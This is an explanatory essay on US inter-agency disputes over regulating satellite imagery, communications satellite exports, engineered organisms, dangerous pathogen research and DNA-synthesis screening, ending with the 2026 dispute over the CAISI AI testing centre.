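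For a national security order, the Secretary of Defense must personally make the decision after consulting the Director of National Intelligence and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The order should cover the smallest area for the shortest time, and officials must consider milder measures, such as delaying or blurring the images. Commerce must then notify the companies immediately. The Secretary of Commerce can take an objection to the White House but must impose the order in the meantime. Security agencies therefore have the advantage during both licensing and shutter-control disputes, since the company has to wait for its licence in the first case and the order stays in force in the second.

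According to Vedda, the government had never used shutter control as of March 2017. No formal order has become public since, even during the 2026 war with Iran.

The government had also kept images off the market by buying them. After the invasion of Afghanistan in October 2001, the Pentagon's mapping agency bought exclusive rights to all Ikonos images of the country. Press reports at the time put the price at about $1.9 million for the first month. The deal became known as "checkbook" shutter control.

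Buying the pictures had several advantages over banning them. The company got paid, and the Secretary of Defense did not have to write down which security interest was at risk. A newspaper would also have found a purchase harder to challenge in court than an order not to publish, which might have looked like the prior restraint Judge Patel had found in the encryption rules. But the purchase worked only because Ikonos was the only commercial satellite that could take such pictures. Another American company launched a competitor that same month, and by 2017 Vedda thought there were too many satellites, many of them foreign, for the government to buy all the pictures.

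### The fight over the 2020 rule

In May 2018 President Trump ordered Commerce to review its licensing rules to reduce the burden on the space industry. Commerce published draft rules in May 2019 that classed satellites as low-risk or high-risk based on their technical capabilities. It also published many of the standard licence conditions for the first time, so companies could comment on them.

Commenters objected to most of the draft rules. Commerce received 27 sets of comments, and many commenters said that nearly every commercial satellite would count as high-risk. Some thought the draft might set the industry back by decades. It would have limited radar images to a resolution of 0.25 metres, slightly coarser than the best foreign images, and banned companies from sending radar data to receivers outside the United States. Companies would also have needed written permission to photograph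 other spacecraft. Breaking Defense's *DoD, Commerce Wrangle New Commercial Remote Sensing Regs* attributes these limits largely to pressure from the Defense Department.

Commerce then wrote a much looser version and sent it to the White House for review in late 2019. Some Defense officials objected, mainly to the changes on radar and on pictures of other satellites. Radar can track vehicles on the ground in any weather, and a close photograph of a secret satellite may reveal what it does. The State Department worried that American companies might break treaty obligations.

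The Pentagon was divided, though. Several of its policy officials agreed with the companies that similar images were already on sale abroad. One industry source blamed the trouble on "backward-looking colonels" and said the intelligence agencies were not the problem. That source had an obvious interest, but other people in industry and government also described a split. Insiders expected the dispute to reach the secretaries of defense and commerce if lower officials couldn't settle it.

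Commerce got most of what it wanted. The final rule dropped the permanent limits on radar, night-time and short-wave infrared images, and based the tiers on foreign availability instead of risk. By contrast, Clinton had let Commerce ignore foreign availability for encryption in 1996. Commerce also made fewer decisions need other departments' agreement, because each one that did could end in a long dispute.

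Defense kept its temporary conditions for new technology and some protection for its satellites. A company in Tier 2 or 3 that wants to take a detailed picture of another satellite must get the owner's consent and give five days' notice, down from thirty. Sources told Breaking Defense that the new dispute procedures had settled State's treaty concerns. Brian Weeden of the Secure World Foundation, a space policy group, thought the rule was "probably 85 percent better than before". He said much of the burden had moved from companies to the national security agencies, which would have to learn to hide things from cameras they could not control.

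### Limits on repeat imaging, 2021–23

The security agencies soon used the power they had kept. By 2021 some companies had enough satellites to photograph the same place many times a day. A series of pictures of an air base can show when aircraft leave and how often, while a single picture shows only which ones are there. NOAA created a category for systems that could return to a place more often than their foreign competitors and put those systems in Tier 3.

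These companies received a secret list of places around the world, usually 60 to 70 according to industry sources. A company could photograph a listed place more often than its foreign competitors only if it gave NOAA 48 hours' notice. Even then, it could take pictures for no more than 25 minutes in any hour, during at most three hours every two days, for a total of 75 minutes.

One company official told Breaking Defense that the limits were "WORSE" than the old ones. Another worried that NOAA had no deadline for responding to a notice. Government officials replied that the limits covered only a few sensitive places and that the 2020 rule had always allowed such limits. A spokesperson for the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the mapping agency's successor, said that the intelligence agencies and the Defense Department proposed all temporary conditions.

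The expiry dates helped end 39 temporary conditions, which NOAA removed from its licences on 19 July 2023, three years after the rule took effect. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that Defense had not made a compelling case for keeping them. NOAA lifted the limits on repeat imaging, on one common type of radar and on pictures of other satellites. According to ExecutiveGov, restrictions remained on less than 1% of the Earth's surface. SpaceNews noted that NOAA kept a "small number" of Tier 3 conditions for security reasons.

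If Defense had delayed, the restriction would have ended, whereas delay under the 1989 memorandum on encryption standards had helped the NSA. Anyone who wanted a limit had to keep justifying it, and extending it beyond three years required a request from a cabinet secretary. That probably discouraged requests for limits that were useful but not very important.

### Withholding images during the 2026 war

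The 2020 rule was still in force in August 2026. A March 2026 proposal to coordinate space licences across agencies would let NOAA's imaging office keep its legal duties, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *OSC Releases Updated Mission Authorization Proposal* (2026). But the most important limits on imagery that year came from outside NOAA's published procedure.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran struck back at American bases in the Gulf. Planet Labs, a California company with a large fleet of imaging satellites, began delaying its pictures of the region by 96 hours, then by 14 days. On 4 April it told customers that it would indefinitely withhold pictures dating back to 9 March because the US government had asked all providers to do so. Planet would still release some pictures case by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest (Shakil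 2026, *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*). Another large provider, Vantor, said that the government had not contacted it and that it was applying its own wartime limits.

Planet's email, as quoted by The Jerusalem Post, said the government had asked companies to act "voluntarily", so it seems to have made a request instead of using shutter control. One likely reason is that the government cannot issue a shutter control order to a Tier 1 company. In late 2021 there were 61 Tier 1 licences and only six in Tier 2, so an order would probably have left out most American systems. A request could cover every company, and it did not have to meet the requirements for a formal order, such as limits on area and duration or a decision made personally by the Secretary of Defense.

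American companies had reasons to agree, since none wants to help an enemy hit American soldiers and the government is one of the industry's best customers. Planet restored its Middle East images around the start of July, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026), but the limits returned. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026), drawing on a *New York Times* opinion video, reports that by November they covered wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon, including places where American forces were not officially stationed. Companies were still limiting images of the region in early December (NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока*, 2026).

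Officials and members of Congress feared that Iran was using commercial satellite images to target American forces. Critics pointed out that the same images had revealed damage to Iranian schools and homes, and more damage to American bases than the administration had admitted. Both could be true, because an image that shows a reporter a damaged hangar also shows Iran whether its missile hit.

The limits did not keep the damage secret. In May *The Washington Post* identified at least 228 damaged structures and pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites. The newspaper used 128 satellite images published by Iranian state-affiliated media and checked 109 of them against free images from a European programme (Kelevitch, 2026, *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence*). Iran may also have had Russian help with targeting (The Jerusalem Post, *Iran reportedly used Russian satellites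 to target US bases in Middle East*). The limits may still have helped if American images were sharper or arrived sooner than those Iran could get elsewhere, but no public evidence shows whether the limits prevented an attack.

The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence for a plan to regulate satellite companies that hold government contracts. If Defense and the Director write limits on imagery into those contracts, Commerce would lose more of its control over imagery, and a company's tier would matter less than who its customers are.

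### Did the old rules help foreign competitors?

Commerce argued in 2020 that strict licensing had encouraged foreign competition and led some operators to set up abroad. In 2006 there were 25 American licences and about 29 foreign systems. By 2020 there were 73 American licences, and foreign companies and governments had launched or planned more than 250 additional systems. But the American industry was growing quickly too. NOAA issued well over 100 licences in those 14 years, compared with about 25 in the previous 14. Many countries also wanted their own satellites for military reasons and would have built them whatever NOAA did.

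Comparing radar with optical imagery gives better evidence. The government let American companies sell optical images that were better than foreign ones, and the companies kept their lead for years. It was much stricter about radar, and in 2017 Vedda called the American rules an "insurmountable barrier" to entering the commercial radar market. By then Germany, Italy, Israel, India, Japan and South Korea had radar satellites with one-metre resolution. This pattern fits Commerce's claim, though other differences between the two markets may explain part of it.

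This evidence is mostly about limits on what companies could sell. The evidence about slow reviews is thinner. NOAA acknowledged in 2020 that applications for new kinds of imaging had regularly faced long delays, and one industry source recalled cases that took more than a year. Nobody seems to have measured how many sales or companies the country lost to these delays. Commerce was also defending its new rule, so its account of the old one is probably unfavorable.

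### Communications satellites

The same argument over lost markets shaped the export rules for communications satellites, which relay telephone calls and television. State originally licensed their export, but Commerce took over licensing for some in 1992, and Clinton moved the rest there in 1996. The main security worry was the rockets that launched them. China offered cheap launches, and engineers who helped fix its rockets might also be helping to fix its missiles.

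In February 1996 a Chinese rocket crashed just after take-off with an American-built satellite on board. Engineers from the American companies Loral and Hughes helped review the accident and shared findings with China without a licence. A House committee later concluded that they had helped make Chinese rockets more reliable. Congress responded by putting such satellites back on State's Munitions List from March 1999. Because this was a statute, a president could not reverse it alone, whereas Clinton had been able to take encryption off the list himself.

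Manufacturers said the change ruined their business abroad. Their trade association cited a fall in the American share of world satellite exports from 73% in 1995 to 25% in 2005. These figures can't show that the change caused the whole fall, because the period starts four years before the change and includes the telecommunications crash of the early 2000s and the growth of strong European competitors. The world market was also only a couple of dozen large satellites a year, so a few orders could move the percentages a lot.

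There is better evidence that the controls changed what foreign companies built. To let customers launch from China, a French manufacturer designed a satellite without the American parts that needed a State licence, and advertised it as free of American controls. Vedda also thinks strict controls led many countries to invest in technology that made them independent of American suppliers.

In 2012 the Defense and State departments reported to Congress that most communications satellites could safely leave the Munitions List. Their report carried more weight than the industry's figures, because State was offering to give up jurisdiction and Defense had no sales to gain. Congress returned the decision to the president in 2013, and in November 2014 jurisdiction over most commercial communications satellites went back to Commerce. State kept jurisdiction over the more sensitive ones, and the ban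 on exports to China remained.

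## Biotechnology: engineered organisms and dangerous pathogens

Satellite companies need a licence to operate, but most American biologists have never needed one to start an experiment. The government has influenced their work mainly by funding it. In the 1970s that funding gave the government a good deal of control, because nearly everyone who could alter an organism's genes worked on a federal grant. Companies can now do the same work with investors' money.

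Three regulators share authority over engineered products such as crops and farm animals, and they have argued about which of them should handle a given organism. Research on dangerous pathogens has caused a separate conflict between the agencies that fund science and people who worry about accidents and terrorism.

### The NIH committee

In the early 1970s, scientists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a species of bacteria that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment when colleagues objected. In July 1974, he and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on certain experiments until somebody had assessed the risks.

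The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, set up a Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee that October. In June 1976 NIH issued guidelines that matched precautions to risk. They set four levels of laboratory containment and required riskier experiments to also use weakened bacteria unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. NIH banned some experiments, including any release of engineered organisms into the environment.

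A university that broke the guidelines could lose its grants, but a company without a grant faced no such penalty. In 1977 and 1978 members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to extend the rules to everyone. None passed, partly because scientists lobbied against them and partly because the accidents people had feared did not happen. Most companies followed the guidelines voluntarily.

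NIH funded the research it was supposed to restrain, much as the AEC promoted the reactors it regulated. But NIH's committee worked more openly than the AEC, with public meetings and, from 1978, more members from outside science. It also relaxed the rules as evidence of safety accumulated.

### Ice-minus bacteria

The committee had experience with laboratories, but its first serious trouble involved a potato field. *Pseudomonas syringae*, a bacterium common on leaves, makes a protein that helps ice crystals form just below freezing. Steven Lindow and Nicholas Panopoulos at the University of California, Berkeley, deleted the gene for this protein. They hoped the altered "ice-minus" bacteria, sprayed on potato plants, would crowd out the natural ones and protect the crop from light frosts.

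NIH approved a field test in 1983. Jeremy Rifkin, a campaigner against genetic engineering, sued, and in May 1984 a federal judge stopped the test because NIH had not properly studied its environmental effects. An appeals court agreed in February 1985.

Meanwhile, the EPA had claimed jurisdiction. It reasoned that bacteria that cause frost damage are pests, so bacteria sprayed to displace them are a pesticide. The label was slightly odd for a microbe with a missing gene, but it gave the EPA legal authority over companies, which NIH lacked. Advanced Genetic Sciences, a firm in Oakland, wanted to test its own ice-minus bacteria on strawberries and got an EPA permit in November 1985. It then emerged that the firm had already injected the bacteria into trees on its roof without permission. The EPA suspended the permit and fined the company, neither of which NIH could have done.

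The strawberry test finally went ahead in April 1987, after vandals had pulled up some of the plants. Lindow's potato test followed within days. Researchers saw no harm from either, but nobody ever sold the engineered bacteria.

### The Coordinated Framework of 1986

By the mid-1980s a company with an engineered organism could not easily tell whether it needed permission from NIH, the EPA, the Department of Agriculture (USDA) or all three. In response, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) issued the Coordinated Framework for the Regulation of Biotechnology in June 1986. The framework assumed that existing laws were adequate, and it created no new agency or law. It also assumed that regulators should judge a product by what it is and how people will use it, not by whether it was engineered. Where two agencies had to review the same product, one would lead the review.

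An organism therefore goes to whichever agency has a law that fits it:

| Agency | Main laws | What brings an organism under its authority |
|---|---|---|
| USDA | Plant pest and animal disease laws | It might harm crops or livestock, or its developer used material from a plant pest |
| EPA | Pesticide and toxic substances laws | It kills or displaces a pest, or it is a new microbe for industrial use |
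| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Food and drug law | People or animals will eat it, or it counts as a drug |

Corn that makes its own insecticide falls under all three agencies. USDA decides whether the company can plant a field trial, the EPA decides whether the insecticide in the plant is safe, and the FDA is responsible for the corn as food, although its review before sale is voluntary. In 1998 the EPA approved one such corn, StarLink, for animal feed only, because it could not rule out that the insecticidal protein caused allergies. The approval depended on farmers and grain dealers keeping StarLink apart from other corn. In September 2000 campaigners found its DNA in taco shells, and food companies had to recall hundreds of products. Health officials found no evidence that anyone had an allergic reaction to the protein. But the EPA had no practical way to enforce the separation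 in grain silos, and the FDA had to deal with the consequences.

The same product can also move from one agency to another depending on how its maker describes its purpose. The British company Oxitec engineered male mosquitoes whose offspring die young, and the FDA first reviewed them as an animal drug. In October 2017 the FDA announced that a mosquito meant to reduce the mosquito population is a pesticide, which the EPA regulates, while one meant to prevent disease in people is still a drug. The EPA approved a trial in 2020, and Oxitec released the insects in Florida in 2021.

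Sometimes no agency wants to regulate a new product. In 2003 a Texas company was about to sell zebrafish with a gene that makes them fluoresce. The FDA treats the altered DNA in an engineered animal as a drug, because it changes how the animal's body works, so the agency could have required approval. It declined on the grounds that nobody eats aquarium fish and that there was no evidence these fish posed more of a threat to the environment than ordinary zebrafish. USDA and the EPA had no obvious claim to jurisdiction either. The decision was probably sensible for a tropical fish that would not survive in most American rivers, but a riskier pet might have escaped review too.

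### The fight over farm animals

The FDA's treatment of DNA as a drug was much less popular with livestock breeders. The company AquaBounty sought approval for a faster-growing salmon for about twenty years before the FDA granted it in November 2015. Breeders wanted to deal with USDA, which they knew better and expected to be quicker.

In December 2020 USDA proposed to take over regulation of most engineered farm animals from the FDA. USDA would judge whether the animals were safe to eat and how they affected the environment, and the FDA would keep regulating seafood, according to Morgan Lewis' *USDA's Proposal to Take Back Regulatory Oversight of GM Animals from FDA* (2021). USDA already inspected livestock and slaughterhouses, and it argued for "end-to-end regulatory oversight" by one department.

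The two sides were to divide the work through a memorandum of understanding. On 11 January 2021 Stephen Hahn, the FDA's commissioner, told his superiors at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) that he would not sign the memorandum because he doubted it was legal and worried about the health risks. Two days later Brett Giroir, an assistant secretary at HHS, signed it in his place, as FERN's *Over FDA objections, Trump administration says USDA can regulate GE livestock* recounts. USDA announced the agreement on 19 January, the last full day of the Trump administration. Hahn responded on Twitter that the FDA had "no intention of abdicating our public health mandate", as quoted in Agri-Pulse's *New MOU aims to give USDA authority over GE animals*.

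HHS had some legal basis for overruling Hahn, since the food and drug law gives most of its powers to the secretary of HHS, who delegates them to the commissioner. *HHS, FDA dispute spills out onto Twitter* (Mezher, 2021) describes the memorandum as one of several moves HHS made in those months to take power back from the FDA. The conflict was therefore partly between the FDA and its parent department, and USDA benefited from it.

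The memorandum failed because it would take effect only after both USDA and the FDA had published it on their websites, and the FDA never did, according to the advocacy group IATP. The FDA had lost the argument inside its own department, but it kept its jurisdiction by not posting the memorandum, with help from the change of president. It went on regulating the animals, as Inside Health Policy reported, and in April 2025 it approved a pig that resists a costly respiratory disease.

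### USDA's plant rule

With plants, by contrast, USDA had authority but was reluctant to use it. The history below comes mostly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Summary Judgment* (2024).

In 1987 the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), the part of USDA that protects crops, began to require permits for engineered plants under its authority over plant pests. The crops themselves were not pests, but most developers carried new genes into them with material from a pest, typically a bacterium that causes growths on plants. APHIS treated any plant made this way as a possible pest until the developer showed otherwise. At first, this covered nearly all engineered plants. Later methods needed no pest material, and in 2016 APHIS told a Pennsylvania scientist that it would not regulate his mushroom, which he had gene-edited to brown more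 slowly.

In 2000, Congress had given USDA a broader power to regulate "noxious weeds", plants that can harm crops, livestock, public health or the environment. This would have let APHIS regulate a plant based on the harm it might do, regardless of how its developer made it. USDA's auditors pressed APHIS to use this power in 2005. APHIS proposed doing so in 2008, received more than 88,000 comments, and withdrew the proposal in 2015. That year the auditors complained that APHIS had still not acted. APHIS tried again in January 2017, writing that looking only at pest risk was "not sufficient to properly identify all risks". It withdrew the new proposal later that year, after commenters said it would hinder innovation.

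The rule APHIS finally adopted in May 2020 left out noxious weeds. It also exempted plants that conventional breeding could have produced and certain crop-trait combinations that APHIS had already found harmless. APHIS now said it saw no reason to overhaul its weed rules, which had "functioned well over the years".

Farm and environmental groups sued, and on 2 December 2024 Judge James Donato struck down the rule as arbitrary and capricious, the legal standard for decisions an agency has not adequately justified (Bloomberg Law, *Genetically Engineered Organism Rule Gets Struck Down by Court*, 2024). Permits and decisions that APHIS had already issued stayed valid. Within weeks APHIS went back to its pre-2020 rules, including the "Am I Regulated" procedure, through which developers ask whether their plant is covered.

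The groups had wanted closer oversight, and it isn't clear that they got it. The 2020 rule exempted many plants but covered engineered plants by default. After two decades of work, APHIS is back to the test in its older rules, which it had called inadequate. Under that test, a developer who avoids pest material may still fall outside the agency's authority altogether.

### The case for the framework

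The framework has a better record than this history might suggest. Engineered crops reached the market in the mid-1990s and now make up more than 90% of American corn, soybeans and cotton. In 2016 the National Academies, which advise the government on science, reviewed hundreds of studies and found no good evidence that food from these crops was riskier to eat than food from conventional crops. Europe regulated crops more cautiously, based on how they were made, and approved almost no new engineered crops for planting.

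Using existing agencies also had practical advantages. Congress did not have to agree on a new law, which it had failed to do in the 1970s. The EPA already had experts on pesticides and the FDA had experts on food, whereas a new biotechnology agency would have had to recruit such experts or borrow them, as NBS borrowed its cryptographers from the NSA.

It is harder to say how much credit the framework deserves, because a weaker system would have produced much the same safety record if these crops were never especially dangerous. The framework also worked best for products similar to those its laws were written for. Corn that makes a pesticide fits pesticide law reasonably well, but a salmon whose engineered DNA is legally a drug fits drug law much less well, and its developer faced years of delay as a result.

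### Select agents

None of the three product regulators controls who may possess dangerous pathogens. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a laboratory technician with white supremacist connections, ordered plague bacteria by mail from a supplier in Maryland. Owning them was legal, so prosecutors charged him with fraud for misrepresenting himself in the order. In response, Congress passed a law in 1996 requiring the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) to regulate transfers of listed pathogens and toxins, known as select agents. Laboratories that already held select agents did not have to register unless they transferred them.

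In autumn 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to journalists and two senators. Five people died and seventeen others fell ill. The FBI had to work out who might have had the bacteria, but there was no complete list of the laboratories that held them. A 2002 law closed this gap by requiring anyone who possesses, uses or transfers a select agent to register.

The CDC runs the programme for agents that threaten people, and USDA runs it for those that threaten crops and animals. Some agents, including anthrax, threaten both people and livestock. A laboratory that holds one of these can register with either agency, and the two follow matching rules. The agencies handle this overlap without much trouble, perhaps because neither gains anything when a laboratory chooses it over the other.

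As part of the programme, the FBI checks criminal, immigration and other records for everyone who will have access to select agents. The CDC or USDA must refuse access to anyone the law bars, such as people with serious criminal convictions. The FBI also investigates thefts and attacks.

These checks would probably not have stopped the anthrax letters. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at an Army laboratory, who killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. The National Research Council found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker was a trusted government scientist who needed access to anthrax for his work.

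The programme also has an independence problem, because the CDC and USDA both run laboratories that work with select agents. GAO criticised this arrangement in 2017. By then the agencies had reduced the conflict by inspecting each other's laboratories, but the programme is still part of the departments it regulates.

### The H5N1 papers

The select agent rules control who holds a pathogen. They had little to offer when the problem was a scientific paper.

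In 2011 two teams with NIH grants, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely infected people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. The scientists wanted to know whether the virus could cause a pandemic and which mutations to watch for in birds. Critics feared that an accident, or someone repeating the work, could start a pandemic.

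Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts set up in 2004, to read both. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the details someone would need to repeat the work. HHS passed this advice to the journals. But the heads of NIH and its infectious disease institute, which had paid for the research, defended the work in *The Washington Post* as a risk worth taking.

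The compromise failed because flu researchers in countries with H5N1 outbreaks had a legitimate need for the missing details, and nobody could devise a system for giving the details only to them. The government could have tried to classify the work, but a Dutch laboratory had done half of it. In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting, made up largely of flu experts, favoured full publication.

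NIH then asked the board to review revised versions of both papers. At the end of March the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's and 12–6 to publish Fouchier's. Members who had changed their minds said the revisions made the risks clearer and the benefits more convincing. Michael Osterholm, who voted against Fouchier's paper, complained in a leaked letter that NIH had arranged the meeting to favour publication. His complaint was plausible, because NIH ran the board's office and chose much of what the board heard, though six members still voted no. Both papers appeared in full by the end of June.

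The board could only advise. NIH could have refused the grants years earlier but had seen no reason to. Only the Dutch government used a legal power over publication, requiring Fouchier to obtain an export licence before he could send his revised paper to an American journal.

### From review to prohibition, 2012–26

During the board's March meeting, the government issued its first policy on "dual use research of concern", which required funders to review certain experiments on 15 agents. After a series of accidents at federal laboratories in 2014, the Obama administration stopped funding research that gives the influenza, SARS and MERS viruses new abilities, known as gain-of-function research. A 2017 framework ended that pause (Reason, 2025). It required NIH and other HHS funders to send the department's review committee any proposal for work that might create a potential pandemic pathogen.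 The funders decided which proposals met that description, and over the next several years they sent only a handful.

A broader policy followed in May 2024, giving universities more of the work of spotting dangerous proposals. Universities spent a year preparing for it to take effect on 6 May 2025, but it never applied to them. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order that told OSTP to replace the policy within 120 days and directed agencies to end funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

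OSTP missed its deadline for a replacement policy by more than ten months. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026) reports that funders suspended 40 projects in the meantime, about half of them on tuberculosis. The U.S. Government issued the new policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), on 20 July 2026. It replaces the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024 and leaves the select agent rules unchanged.

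The new policy applies to any biological agent and has no list of pathogens. It covers seven outcomes, such as making an agent more harmful, helping it spread, widening the range of species it infects, or bringing back an extinct agent. Research can't receive federal money if it seeks one of these outcomes, or has a substantial risk of causing it, and "could result in significant negative societal consequences." The policy also forbids funding life sciences research in countries the government classes as of concern.

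If a university scientist wants to study how a bat virus enters cells, and the work might make the virus infect more species, the application now goes like this:

1. The scientist states in writing whether the work could have one of the seven outcomes.
2. If it could, she and a committee of at least five experts at her university write a preliminary analysis of the risks and benefits.
3. If the funder is interested, they write a full assessment and a plan for avoiding the dangerous result.
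4. A single review body for the whole government considers the plan, normally within 90 days, and makes a recommendation. Its members include specialists in law enforcement and national security as well as biology.
5. The funder decides.

A scientist or university that breaks the rules can immediately lose federal funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The review body can also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists declare that their work carries no such risk. These audits address the weakness of the 2017 framework, under which almost nobody outside the funder saw the proposals it had chosen not to refer. But the funder still makes the final decision, so the review body has less power than it would if its concurrence were required.

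Scientists disagreed about the policy, and some who wanted stricter rules disliked this version. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a long-standing critic of gain-of-function research, thought it was so uncertain that it could turn out either too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thought it was meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. The definition leaves a lot to judgement. Growing a bacterium that resists an antibiotic is a routine way to study resistance, and whether the policy now forbids it depends on how a reviewer imagines the consequences for society.

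By late 2026 the policy was in force but not fully in operation. The review body was due by mid-October. The document gives two different deadlines for agencies' detailed guidance, 17 November and mid-January 2027. Until the agencies have issued that guidance and the review body is working, the May 2025 suspension continues for any project that might count as dangerous.

### Privately funded research

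These rules are conditions on grants, as NIH's were in 1976, so they bind only those who accept the grants. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping dangerous research by everyone in the United States would take "additional statutory action". The policy leaves private funding to a working group.

The policy does cover some privately funded research. A university that takes any federal funding for life sciences must check all life sciences research on its premises, including work that a company or foundation pays for, and report dangerous projects to its main funder every year. But a firm that receives no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures. Its main incentive is that ignoring them might count against it if it later applies for a federal grant or contract.

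| Control in late 2026 | Who runs it | Does it cover a company with no federal funding? |
|---|---|---|
| Select agent rules | CDC and USDA, with FBI checks | Yes, if the company holds a listed agent |
| Ban on funding dangerous research | Funding agencies and the new review body | No |
| DNA-synthesis screening | NIST, HHS and USDA | No |

In 2017 a Canadian team led by David Evans announced that it had rebuilt horsepox, a smallpox relative thought to be extinct, from DNA fragments ordered by mail for about $100,000. Tonix, a New York drug company, paid for the work because it wanted a safer smallpox vaccine. Horsepox is not known to be dangerous to people, but the method was likely to work for smallpox too. The 2026 policy would forbid federal funding for such a project, but Tonix could still pay for it.

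In December 2022, a city inspector in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running out of a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. Inside was an unlicensed laboratory that apparently made medical test kits. It held about a thousand mice and containers labelled with the names of diseases, including HIV and malaria. Local officials had trouble finding a federal agency that would take charge. The CDC checked the labels for select agents, found none, and did not test the samples. Nothing suggests that the owners were making weapons. But because the laboratory took no grants and apparently held no select agents, nobody had a reason under the federal rules to know it was there.

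The government could narrow this gap without Congress. HHS can add agents to the select agent list, which also binds private laboratories. In November 2021 it added viruses that combine parts of the viruses behind SARS and Covid-19, so anyone who wants to make one now needs permission. But a list can only cover risks that somebody has already thought of, which is why the 2026 policy abandoned lists. The broad definition therefore applies to researchers with federal money, while everyone else only has to follow the narrower list.

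The policy also exempts most purely computational research, including software that designs new organisms, as long as nobody makes the organisms. The agencies that test AI models for biological risk do so under other arrangements.

### DNA-synthesis screening

Scientists who want a particular gene usually order the DNA from a company that makes it to order. The company can compare the requested DNA with known pathogens and check who the customer is. In 2006, journalists from *The Guardian* had a piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a home address, a stunt that may have pushed governments and companies towards screening, according to IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis*.

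The government published voluntary guidance in 2010, and the larger suppliers adopted their own standards. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces how a later version became a condition of research funding under President Biden, until the May 2025 order left it in doubt. The new National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening came out on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late.

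By October 2027 anyone with federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA only from approved suppliers. A supplier must check its customers, screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) with software that NIST has tested, and report suspicious orders to federal authorities such as the FBI. The policy also covers benchtop machines that print DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. New machines will have to refuse any job that the screening software has not authorised.

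NIST writes the standards for nucleic acid synthesis screening and tests the software, while HHS keeps the public list of approved suppliers in coordination with USDA, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Suppliers mostly vouched for themselves under the 2024 rules, so independent testing is an improvement. But NIST's duties depend on available funding, and the policy doesn't guarantee enough. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, pointed out that NIST has a lot to do in a short time (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). NIST, then called NBS, was in much the same position with computer security in 1987.

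Kevin Esvelt of MIT supports the policy but worries that a determined person could split an order among suppliers or stay below the length limit. Gronvall notes that the policy does not cover the benchtop machines already in laboratories and that people can alter a pathogen without ordering any synthetic DNA.

The policy's failure to cover privately funded customers also affects suppliers' incentives to screen. A supplier with both university and private customers will probably screen everyone, because running two systems is a nuisance. One that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and can undercut suppliers that do. This helps explain why major American suppliers want a law that covers the whole market, which NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* also recommends. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an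 inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) adds that foreign suppliers might adopt American rules to keep selling to American customers.

Bipartisan bills were pending in the House and Senate in November 2026. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to combine them and have the Commerce Department write binding rules for every supplier. HHS, which wrote the original guidance and keeps the current list, would then lose the main role.

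## The 2026 dispute over who tests frontier AI models

NIST, which tests the software for screening DNA orders, also houses the government's main centre for testing AI models. In 2026 officials at Commerce, the White House and the security agencies fought over whether the centre should keep that job. Reporters learned most of what happened from anonymous sources, who often had a stake in the outcome. The president's orders, most of the personnel changes and the deletion of one web page are on the record.

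### A testing centre that cannot compel anyone

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute with Elizabeth Kelly as its first director (NIST, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*). Leading AI companies agreed to let its staff test new models. After President Trump returned to office, the institute narrowly escaped deep cuts (Axios, *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*, 2025). In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It stayed inside NIST, which described it as the industry's main government contact for testing (NIST, 2025).

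A company that works with CAISI gives it access to a model before release. CAISI's staff test the model on tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and tell the company what they learn. No law requires a company to take part or to fix anything, and no other agency has to act on the results. In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* credited CAISI with some of the best technical staff in Washington but found that it had little influence over what the government did.

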